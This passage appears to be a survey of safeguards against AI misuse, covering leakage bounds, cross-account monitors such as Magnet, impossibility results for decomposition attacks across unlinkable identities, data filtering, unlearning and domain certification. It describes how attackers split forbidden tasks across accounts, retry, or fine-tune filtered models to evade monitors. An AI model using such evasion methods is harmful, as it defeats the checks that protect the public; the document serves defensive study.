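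An employee who has forgotten the combination wants the same information as the thief. Knowing the forbidden answer would settle the employee's question, so $V$ is zero. If every possible combination counts as forbidden, $W$ is also zero, and the employee can learn no more than $\varepsilon$. If someone instead asks whether the soup is hot, knowing the combination would not help answer the question, so $V$ is large enough to allow a full answer.

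The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's claim that such defences "inevitably" reduce usefulness. The loss depends on how much legitimate questions overlap with forbidden ones. It would be severe for security staff who want the same list of weaknesses as an attacker, and small for most other people. The theorem also assumes that the same mechanism serves everyone. An office that checked who was asking could give its own staff a higher limit.

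### What the company would have to know

To apply the guarantee, a company needs a list of forbidden questions and their forbidden answers, because the guarantee covers only the listed questions. WMDP provides such a list for an experiment, but its questions are only a proxy for the ones that matter most.

The company must also know what its adversaries already believe. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that for any useful database, there is some piece of outside information that turns its answers into a privacy breach. Suppose, for example, that a person's exact height is a secret, and an adversary has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights by nationality then lets the adversary work out her height, even if she isn't in it.

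The same can happen to the office assistant. If a thief has overheard that the combination is twice the height of the local mountain in metres, the assistant reveals the combination by saying the mountain is 1,926 metres high. A company that wanted to protect against every belief a thief might hold would have to withhold nearly every informative answer. It therefore has to decide which beliefs are plausible, and the guarantee doesn't cover a thief with an unexpected clue.

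Privacy researchers tried to define a breach by comparing an adversary's beliefs before and after seeing a database's answers. Dwork explains that they gave this up because any useful database changes what people believe, so a change in belief can't be the test of a breach. Differential privacy instead compares the outputs with and without one person's record, which requires no assumption about what the adversary knows. Glukhov and colleagues present their work as a parallel to differential privacy, but their measure compares beliefs, so the adversary's outside knowledge is a problem again.

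Differential privacy hides what is particular to one record but lets people learn what many records have in common, and hazardous knowledge usually appears in many records. The protection weakens quickly as the number of records grows, because the factor that bounds one record's influence, $e^{\varepsilon}$, becomes $e^{c\varepsilon}$ for $c$ records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.1 for one document but about 22,000 for a fact that appears in 100 documents. A model trained in this way might protect a secret that appeared once in its training data but still reveal the contents of a chemistry textbook.

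Simpler limits can still be useful where the secrets are easy to list. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a program that limits what a cloud-based AI agent learns about a user's private data. The program scores each field in a record by how much it would help identify the record, and blocks any release that would take the total past a threshold. The paper presents this as a practical rule, not a full information-theoretic guarantee. Nobody has comparable scores for facts about biology or hacking. Even with such scores, the company would have to attribute every question to the right person, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* shows that it can't do so reliably when an attacker uses identities the company can't connect.

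## Monitoring requests across conversations and accounts

A limit on what a person learns from all of a model's answers is useful only if the company knows which answers that person received. Most of the filters described so far are stateless, meaning they judge each request or conversation alone. A stateful safeguard also uses earlier requests. Several groups built stateful safeguards in 2026 and found that they catch more decomposition attacks, as long as the attacker's requests can be linked to one another.

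### Finding related requests among many users

An attacker can spread the pieces of a task over many accounts, so a monitor that reads one account at a time may never receive enough evidence to raise an alarm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that looks for connections between accounts while the requests are still coming in. (Brown also led the 2025 study in which a weak model split up biology questions for GPT-5.) The monitor works in four steps:

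1. An ordinary filter gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another program turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The monitor compares this list with the averages of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
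4. If the request is fairly suspicious in itself, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

If four accounts each asked the office assistant one question about the digits of the safe's combination, their conversations would probably be grouped in the same cluster. No question is alarming on its own, but a model that reads all four can work out that the answers together would reveal the combination.

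The system compares each new conversation with the cluster averages, which are far fewer than the earlier conversations, because comparing it with every earlier one would be too slow for a busy service. The language model in the last step processes only a small share of the traffic, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, the researchers had one model plan a hacking exercise and pass innocent-looking pieces of it to a more capable model in separate conversations. They mixed these conversations into ordinary coding and web sessions. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

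| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor was better at both traffic levels, and it caught attacks about 30% earlier. But both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic, and a large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false refusal rate of 2.35%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would also refuse more than 20,000 of them. An attacker who has one request blocked may already have most of what they need from their other requests.

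Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, and the researchers used the results to improve it. The testers found that it also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues still conclude that their method "does not solve distributed misuse", because an attacker can, with enough effort, disguise how the pieces are connected.

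### Keeping an inventory for each user

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) start from the user's account instead of clusters of similar text. Experts first break each known type of attack into its components. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied. It ignores the user's requests because users can easily lie about their purpose, while the answers show what the user received.

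The marks for session $j$ form a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$. The user's inventory after $n$ sessions is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so a component that appears in any session stays in the inventory. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of the components of any listed attack. For the thief who asks four questions about the safe, the inventory would go from 1000 to 1100, 1110 and 1111, and fifty conversations about soup in between would change nothing. This count is cruder than the leakage total that Glukhov and colleagues proposed, but a company can compute it without knowing what the user believed beforehand.

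In 336 test scenarios, Magnet found 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately found 44.6%. Another detector, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, found 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions. The inventory helped more when the researchers filled the history with repeated material. The 20-message detector's rate then fell to 43%, while Magnet's fell to 66%.

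The tests covered only two kinds of harm, and the method can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down. It also assumes that the attacker stays on one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details or devices, but they did not test this.

The case for using history is stronger within a single conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared monitors that read only the current message with monitors that read the whole conversation so far. They scored each monitor by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. On decomposition attacks, reading the whole conversation raised the score by 0.033 to 0.089 for all nine models tested both ways. With Google's Gemma 4, for example, the score rose from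 0.909 to 0.961.

Unlike the single-message monitor, the cumulative one rated the user's requests as well as the assistant's actions. A third version rated only the assistant's latest action but read the whole conversation for context, and it too beat the single-message monitor with all nine models. This suggests that the advantage comes from reading the conversation history.

The monitors were worse at choosing when to intervene. In the main comparison, even the best monitor gave its first warning after the first harmful act but before the attack was complete in only half of the cases. Most of the other warnings came too early, usually during preparation such as searching public pages, which innocent people also do.

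### Two offices with identical records

Each of these methods needs a connection between the pieces, such as similar wording, a shared account or a single conversation. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Bowen Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University study what happens when an attacker leaves no such connection. They assume that the service can store all past requests, has unlimited computing power and can identify exactly which piece of which harmful task each request would supply, but not who will put the answers together.

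Suppose two offices use the same assistant, and in each, four accounts ask one question apiece about the digits of the office safe's combination. In one office, a thief controls all four accounts. In the other, the accounts belong to four employees who have never met, each checking one thing they half remember. The questions have the same wording, order and timing in both offices.

A monitor that relies on this record must treat the two offices alike, assuming any random choices it makes come out the same in both. If it lets the assistant answer all four questions, the thief opens the safe in one office and nothing happens in the other. Refusing everyone would stop the thief, but the monitor still couldn't distinguish the two offices.

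Analysing the requests more cleverly does not help. The assistant's draft answers, its internal signals and any suspicion score computed from them are the same in both offices because they all follow from the same requests. Even probes do not help, because the monitor needs a fact about the people who sent the requests, and the requests do not contain it.

### The price of stopping the attacker

The service can still stop the thief by refusing some innocent people too, and Sun and colleagues calculate how many. Suppose that the thief needs all four answers, because the safe sounds an alarm after one wrong try, and can ask each question only once. Innocent employees ask the same questions:

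| Question | Innocent employees who ask it |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two digits | 10 |
| Second digit minus the first | 6 |
| Sum of the last two digits | 3 |
| Third digit minus the fourth | 8 |

The service cannot tell the thief from the three employees who ask the same question. If it blocks the thief's request for the sum of the last two digits with probability $r$, it also blocks each employee's request with probability $r$, causing $3r$ false refusals on average. Blocking any of the other questions would cause more. Stopping the thief for certain therefore means three false refusals, and a service that accepts only one on average can stop the thief at most a third of the time.

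The general result has the same structure. For each harmful task, let $d$ be the number of innocent requests for its least requested piece. Let $D$ be the sum of $d$ over all tasks, and let $B$ be the service's limit on the average number of innocent requests it blocks.

1. To stop one task with probability $r$, the service must block at least $dr$ innocent requests on average.
2. To stop every task with probability $r$, it must block at least $Dr$, assuming that the tasks have no pieces in common. So $B \ge Dr$, and $r$ can be at most $B/D$.
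3. An attack succeeds whenever the service fails to stop it, so the lowest attack success rate that the service can guarantee for every task is

$$\text{attack success} = 1 - \frac{B}{D},$$

or zero if $B$ is larger than $D$. The service can reach this limit with one random choice. With probability $B/D$ it blocks everybody's requests for the least requested piece of each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

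Sun and colleagues built 91 tasks with 365 pieces in total. If each piece has exactly one matched request (an innocent request for the same thing), then $d = 1$ for every task and $D = 91$. Stopping every attack then requires blocking 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%. If the service may block only 1% of them, then $B = 3.65$, and the attack success rate is $1 - 3.65/91$, or about 96%.

The team's full collection has 11,393 matched requests, spread unevenly over the pieces, which helps the service because it can focus its refusals on the pieces that few people want. Stopping every attack then requires refusing 17.5% of the matched requests, while capping refusals at 1% leaves an attack success rate of about 94%. Overlap between tasks also helps, since one refusal can obstruct several attacks. When the researchers merged pieces so that tasks shared 80% of them, the share of requests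 that had to be refused to stop every attack fell to 13.4%.

If hardly anyone else requests an essential piece of a task, $d$ in the formula is close to zero, and the service can refuse that piece to everybody with little effect on other users. Some steps towards a biological weapon may be like this. Hacking tools are harder to block this way because someone could assemble them from ordinary functions that a great many programmers need. Nobody seems to have measured $d$ for dangerous biology, so the approach is promising there but untested.

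### Familiar accounts and repeated attempts

The limit applies when the service can't tell from the accounts who the attacker is. But if innocent users repeatedly request a piece from the same long-standing accounts, and the attacker has to use a new account, the service can answer the long-standing accounts and refuse new ones. In the best arrangement that Sun and colleagues studied, this stopped every attack while refusing 0.8% of the matched requests. They also sampled 800 arrangements that randomly assigned the innocent requests to groups of accounts. Under a 1% cap, the median attack success rate in these was 80%.

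Allowing people to try again after a refusal makes things worse for the service. Let $\beta$ be the share of innocent requests that it may block, let $s$ be $D$ divided by the number of matched requests, and let $R$ be the number of attempts that everyone gets. When accounts give no clue, the limit becomes

$$\text{attack success} = 1 - \frac{\beta}{s\,[R - (R-1)\beta]}.$$

In the example with one matched request per piece, $s$ is 0.249. With $\beta = 0.01$, five attempts raise the attack success rate from 96% to 99%. Repeated attempts have a much larger effect in the favourable arrangement with familiar accounts, where attack success under the same 1% cap rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

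Part of this increase comes from how the formula counts refusals. Innocent users also try again, so a service that consistently withholds a piece has to refuse the same user several times, and every refusal uses up some of the cap. If the cap instead limits how many innocent users never get an answer, another of the paper's formulas gives the same attack success rate for any number of attempts. A company that judged its safeguards by how many innocent users they turn away for good could therefore allow retries without losing protection. It would have to refuse consistently, though, because if each attempt has its own chance of getting through, a patient attacker eventually succeeds, like the thief who rewords a request 1,000 times.

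### Ten policies on the same tasks

The theorem describes an ideal service, so Sun and colleagues also tested monitors that a company could build. They began with synthetic programming tasks that had a forbidden purpose. They kept tasks that commercial models refused when given the whole task and that a local model could not complete alone. The local model then split each task into pieces, and a commercial service answered them. The researchers kept only the tasks for which the combined code passed the tests.

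The comparison covered ten policies: no defence, eight defences that a company could build, and one with perfect information about which piece each request would supply. The team set each defence's sensitivity on separate data, aiming to block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The attacker had one attempt at each piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked |
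|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Four of the defences | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Filter on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Judge with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Matching each request to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Perfect recognition, one inventory for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

Only the judge with a running summary stopped any attacks while staying within both caps, and it stopped fewer than one in 40. On 11 families of tasks that were not used to train the defences, every policy that met the caps let through at least 99% of attacks. In a version of that test with many matched requests, a second attempt raised the share to 100%.

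The policy with perfect recognition stopped every attack by treating all users as one person. Once it had given out all but one of a task's pieces, whether to one person or several, it refused the last piece to everyone. When the researchers gave it a separate inventory for each account, it blocked no innocent requests, but an attacker who used a new account for each piece always succeeded. The policy still recognized exactly what each request contributed, but it could not tell that the requests came from the same person.

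One of the four defences that stopped nothing was an adaptation of the cluster monitor that Brown and colleagues had built. This is compatible with their result of 81% to 87%, because the two teams measured different things. The harmless traffic in the earlier test was general coding and web sessions, few of which would involve the pieces of a hacking exercise, whereas the matched requests are for exactly those pieces. A monitor can be good at telling hacking from other work but unable to tell apart two people who want the same function. The adaptation also used a small model, with about 2 billion weights, as its judge, so it may have been weaker than the original. Real traffic probably contains some matched requests among much unrelated material, but neither team measured the proportions on a live service.

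The caps are also a choice. In one of the tests, matched requests made up only 0.061% of all innocent traffic. At that share, blocking a quarter of them, as the policy with perfect recognition did in a different test, would affect about one innocent request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues object that this way of counting understates the burden of monitoring, and they are right that it would fall on a few users who may need the model badly. But companies have accepted such burdens before. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a far greater burden than blocking 1% of the people who ask for a particular piece. The theorem gives the burden that protection imposes, and a company may accept it if it considers the harm grave enough.

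### How well the assumptions fit real attackers

The theorem requires the attacker's requests to be interchangeable with innocent ones, and the researchers designed their experiments to meet this condition. They kept the traffic fixed and counted each request for a given piece as the attacker's equally often. Their results therefore show what follows if the requests are interchangeable, but not how often real requests are.

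Language models also wrote the innocent requests. At first, several monitors could tell these from the original attack requests almost perfectly, but only because every innocent request began with the same 162 characters of background text. With that text removed, the monitors did about as well as chance. This made the experiment fairer, but real programmers may phrase their questions differently from both the innocent requests and the attack requests.

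Real attackers sometimes leave evidence that links their requests. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic linked the more than 3,500 accounts in a campaign to copy its models because they all used one fixed prompt. A monitor that looks for repeated wording would do better against such groups than the theorem suggests, at least until they become more careful.

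The choice of tasks also limits the results. All of them involve programming, because a program can automatically check whether code works. The researchers screened 491 tasks, of which 262 could be split and reassembled successfully, and 91 of those had enough matched requests for the main tests. The attack success rates therefore apply to tasks that divide neatly into pieces many programmers might want, and can't be carried over to chemistry or biology.

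Finally, the analysis assumes that an attacker can obtain any number of unconnected identities at no cost. This is realistic for a well-funded group. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts were behind attempts to copy its models. The assumption is less realistic for a novice working alone, who might have trouble opening even ten accounts with nothing in common.

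Khilar's study independently supports the main conclusion. It tests whether a company can use queries alone to find the accounts of people who collect a model's answers to train a copy. Khilar found that the company can spot the copiers only when their accounts look more alike than those of any group of innocent customers active at the time. Harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off one detector as often as real copying did. But under favourable test conditions, a program given 30% of a campaign's accounts could find nearly all the rest. Copying a model takes thousands of queries and a decomposition attack may take five, so these percentages don't apply to decomposition attacks, but in both problems a little information about who is behind the accounts helps a great deal.

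### Finding out who is asking

A monitor can tell the two offices apart if it has information that isn't in the requests. In the experiments, a monitor told who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any innocent requests. No company has that information, but verifying users' identities would bring a company closer to having it. If each person could have only one account, a thief would have to ask all four questions from that account, and an inventory like Magnet's would fill up.

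Users would lose much of their privacy. The company would hold a record connecting a named person to everything they have asked about their health, marriage or politics, and a government or a thief might obtain it. People without accepted documents would lose access altogether. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance. Most of the models they tested as monitors mistakenly flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the assistant had refused at the first harmful step and the user received no help. If flags go to human reviewers, strangers will read many conversations in which the assistant gave no harmful help.

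Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues list among the possible remedies, could reduce this loss of privacy by letting someone prove that they have only one account without revealing their name. The company could then keep an inventory for an anonymous person. It would still store their questions, though, and some questions identify the person asking. No identity check would stop accomplices who each use a genuine account, or an attacker who gets half of the pieces from another company's model.

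A milder measure is to make new accounts harder to get. A company could charge a fee, require a payment card or make new users wait before they can ask about sensitive subjects. If an account costs $20, hiding a task by splitting it across five accounts costs at least $100, and each retry from a new account adds another $20. That might discourage a teenager but not a government, and students in poor countries would have to pay the same fee. Payment cards and devices can also help a company link an attacker's separate accounts, but this method misses some links and makes some false ones. A family that shares a computer would look like one person, and their unrelated questions could together trigger a false alarm.

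Vetted access, which Anthropic uses for Mythos, instead lowers the theorem's $D$ on the public service. If most people with a legitimate need for a sensitive piece of information can get it through the vetted programme, few innocent requests for it remain on the public service, which can then refuse them all with little loss to legitimate users. At the office, the 27 employees with questions about the safe could go to the head of security, and the assistant could refuse anyone else who asks about it.

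This is probably the most practical of the remedies, because it requires identification only from people who want the riskiest help. It works only to the extent that the vetting is fair and accurate. If the programme turns away organisations that badly need help with their defences, as Moussouris expects of Mythos, the public safeguards will refuse them as well, and they will still lack that help. Vetting can also let the wrong people in, and a company that has approved a customer may monitor that customer less closely.

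A company can also try to control what people do with the answers. If a model writes code that runs only on the company's machines, the customer can use the result without receiving the code, and so can't combine it with other pieces elsewhere. Sun and colleagues include such restrictions among the measures that their theorem doesn't cover. Customers would have to trust the company with more of their data, and they couldn't inspect, change or keep the code. If an assistant only answers questions, the company has little left to control. A thief who has read that the last two digits add up to seven can combine that with the other three answers.

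## Filtered training data and restricted answers

A company can't take back an answer once somebody has it, so some developers try to limit what their systems are able to say. They can leave a subject out of a model's training text or restrict a system to a narrow range of answers. Either method lets a developer make a firmer promise than a filter on a general-purpose model would, but it also reduces what the system can do.

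### Models that anyone can download

Leaving harmful knowledge out of the training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer can't read requests, close accounts or recall copies. Users can switch off any external filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can also undo refusal training cheaply through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights and survive attempts to change them.

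### Leaving biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model could lack dangerous knowledge because it had never learned it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full collection. For the others, the team first removed documents about dual-use biology, using a filter with two steps:

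1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 91% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks and stayed in the collection.
2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the rest and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

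The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8% to 9% of the total and included some harmless science.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but found that always picking the longest option would answer 46% of them correctly. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, though a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles how a trained model processes harmful text, lowered scores further.

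Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' scores on common sense, reading or 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. However, the models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, so the results are little evidence of how much filtering would reduce a leading model's scores.

### How much training it takes to restore the knowledge

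O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the removed topics. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about those topics, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles weakened circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

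Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many and expect the text to be harder to get, judging by what it cost to build WMDP. They add that nobody knows how much effort it would take to assemble a truly dangerous collection.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question even this resistance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They applied a preparatory step to one of the same filtered models, which took little computation and changed none of the model's answers. The model then learned a set of biology questions about as fast as the unfiltered model, reaching 69.3% accuracy after 293 updates, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that filtering may add little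 or no resistance. Their results are less conclusive, because on questions kept out of the training the filtered model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. With only three runs of each model, the size of this gap is uncertain.

Their mathematical argument is stronger. They construct a model that contains no information about a fact but learns it in a single step, so a model's lack of knowledge doesn't by itself guarantee that it will be slow to learn. Similarly, a new employee who doesn't know the combination to a safe can learn it in a few seconds.

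### Why removal after training is weaker

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it, because the network does not store it in a form that developers can cut out cleanly. The usual methods suppress the knowledge, and a little more training brings it back. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied one unlearning method to a model with 800 million weights. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

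Sometimes a user may be able to recover an "unlearned" fact without retraining the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six kinds of indirect question that might do this. If the fact is that an apple is red, for example, a question could refer to the apple by another name or rule out the other colours.

### Giving the model the missing text

A model trained on filtered data can still use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

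This is a serious gap for assistants that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model adds little, because the person could have run the same search. That is true of simple facts, but a novice may need help understanding a paper after finding it. The experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could give that help, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The missing text could also come from another model, as in the experiments that combined a capable model with a compliant one.

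A company that runs its own model could use the weakness to its advantage by keeping dual-use facts in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users.

### Does filtering still work as models grow?

Several groups tested this in 2026 by training models of increasing size, none larger than the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a page on another subject can contain a revealing sentence. An early language model, for example, had picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction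 was about one thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other texts, while a larger model gains more from texts about the subject, which the filter removes.

Undoing the filter may also become harder, but it currently takes very little work. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Larger models lost more ability and took more work to restore, but restoring the largest, with 3 billion weights, cost at most about $80 in computing time. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing medical knowledge while the model was learning everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered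 model, their model with 1 billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

These trends are encouraging, but whether they continue in the largest models is unknown. Anthropic also trained pairs of models, one with harmful text about weapons in its training data and one without. O'Brien wrote in an online thread, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that Anthropic's results broadly agreed with *Deep Ignorance* but were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

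Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Their own method reduced that figure to 60%. It directs most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, a small group of weights that the developer can switch off. A company could train one model this way, then give vetted virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the module before release. Neither method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily, such as making a vaccine and making the virus it protects against.

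### Working out what was removed

Suppose a developer deletes every document containing the safe's combination but misses four notes that answer the thief's arithmetic questions. A model that has learned the notes could work out the combination.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that models can make inferences of this kind. A model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first. To remove a fact reliably, a developer would therefore also have to remove the facts that imply it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes doing this to test scientific ability, by removing a result and everything that implies it, then checking whether the model can derive the result from what is left.

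Someone replying in O'Brien's thread argues that a model that knows a lot of chemistry and biology should be able to fill in the gaps, and that one that can't is not very intelligent. The scaling studies count against the simplest version of this objection, since larger models fell further behind on the missing subject. But those studies mostly measured how well models predict text or answer short questions. They did not test a strong reasoning model that had hours to work on a problem, with software tools and the rest of science to draw on.

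Whether a model can work out facts missing from its training data probably depends on the kind of fact. If somebody chose a safe's combination at random and left no clues, no amount of reasoning will reveal it. Biologists learned many facts by experiment, and a model can't be sure of those by reasoning alone, though it might narrow the possibilities and suggest experiments. But a good programmer can find software flaws by studying the code, so removing texts about hacking would offer less protection than removing texts about pathogens. In either field, a developer would have to know which documents produce which abilities, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established this.

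### Answers from an approved list

The other approach restricts what the system may say without changing what the model knows. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that can return only templates its designer approved in advance. A template is a fixed sentence with gaps, such as "[name] has requested a meeting on [date]." A language model chooses the template that best fits the situation, and people can check every template because there are so few. A program can also always determine whether a template is on a finite list, so an exact filter exists.

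The check covers a template's fixed words but not what fills its gaps. In a template for "an important update about" some topic, the safe's combination could be filled in as the topic. Glukhov and colleagues propose storing the contents of the gaps separately and passing them only to software that needs them.

Even without gaps, users who can phrase requests freely can use the approved answers as a code, as they could with "yes" and "no". With 64 approved answers, three replies are enough to identify the safe's combination ($64^3 = 262{,}144$).

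The designer can prevent this by approving the questions too and fixing one answer to each. The system is then a lookup table and no longer needs a language model while it runs. Glukhov and colleagues warn that checking every combination of questions and answers could be impractical. For a small table without gaps, the designer could instead read all the answers together, since nobody can learn more from some of them than from the whole table. The guarantee is very strong, but the office assistant can then answer only the approved questions.

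### Certifying that an assistant stays on its subject

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise for assistants that serve one purpose, such as a health service's chatbot. The assistant can write new sentences, but there is a mathematical limit on how likely it is to write any given off-topic text.

The method uses two models. A large general model proposes an answer, and a much smaller guide model, trained only on texts about the permitted subject, helps to judge it. Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the large model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. Let $G(y)$ be the probability that the guide would write the same text without seeing the request. If the answer has $N$ tokens, the system accepts it when

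$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where the company chooses $k$, and a lower value is stricter. After a rejection the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then the system declines to answer. The probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the complete system gives answer $y$ satisfies, for every possible request,

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, T\, G(y).$$

An answer $y$ can pass only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, so the probability that a single attempt produces and accepts $y$ is also at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Making $T$ attempts multiplies this limit by at most $T$. The limit does not depend on the request $x$, so it also holds against jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

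For an answer of 20 tokens, with $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, the limit is $2^{100}$ times the probability that the guide gives the answer. If the answer is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/8, the limit is $2^{100} \times 2^{-60} = 2^{40}$, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. If the answer is off topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/256, the limit is $2^{100} \times 2^{-160} = 2^{-60}$, or less than one in a billion billion. If an attacker makes the large model almost certain to write the off-topic text, the system rejects it, because the large model's probability is then far higher than the guide's.

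In a medical test, Emde and colleagues paired a model that had 8 billion weights with a guide that had 184 million. They based the limit on the worst case in a sample of off-topic texts and allowed one attempt per request.

| Limit on each off-topic text in the sample | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| One in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| One in 10 billion | 47.7% |

The scores fell because the system rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 15% of the on-topic answers at the one-in-100,000 limit.

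### What the certificate does not cover

The limit applies to each off-topic text separately, and there are a vast number of such texts. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year. With a limit of one in a billion, a particular forbidden text would appear on average at most about once every three years. But a company usually cares whether any forbidden text appears, and many different wordings could do the same damage.

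The limits for all off-topic texts of a given length add up to $2^{kN}T$ times the chance that the guide would write one of them. In the 20-token example, $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{30}$. Even if the guide wrote an off-topic text only once in a trillion tries, the total would be far above 1 and would guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate this total in practice, so they report the worst case in a sample. The method did much better as an ordinary detector than the total suggests. At its best setting, it rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and only 1% of the on-topic ones.

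The certificate also does not show that on-topic answers are harmless or even correct. A medical assistant could recommend a fatal dose, or an office assistant could reveal the safe's combination, without going off topic. The guide never sees the question, so in an example from the paper, a tax assistant that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due may give the same answer when asked how often to shower. The guide may also be unable to tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Emde and colleagues accept that their method probably can't align a model's behaviour and can only "shush" it. The method also depends on a company running it, since anyone who has the large model's weights can use that model without the guide.

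### The cost in generality

Filtering the training data restricts the model least of the three methods, since it can still answer questions on almost any subject. However, the developer can promise only that restoring the missing knowledge will take some effort, and so far it has taken little. Domain certification limits the probability that the model will produce any given off-topic text under any attack, but the developer must choose one subject and accept that the assistant will refuse some good questions about it. A fixed table can rule out forbidden answers entirely, but only for questions that someone anticipated.

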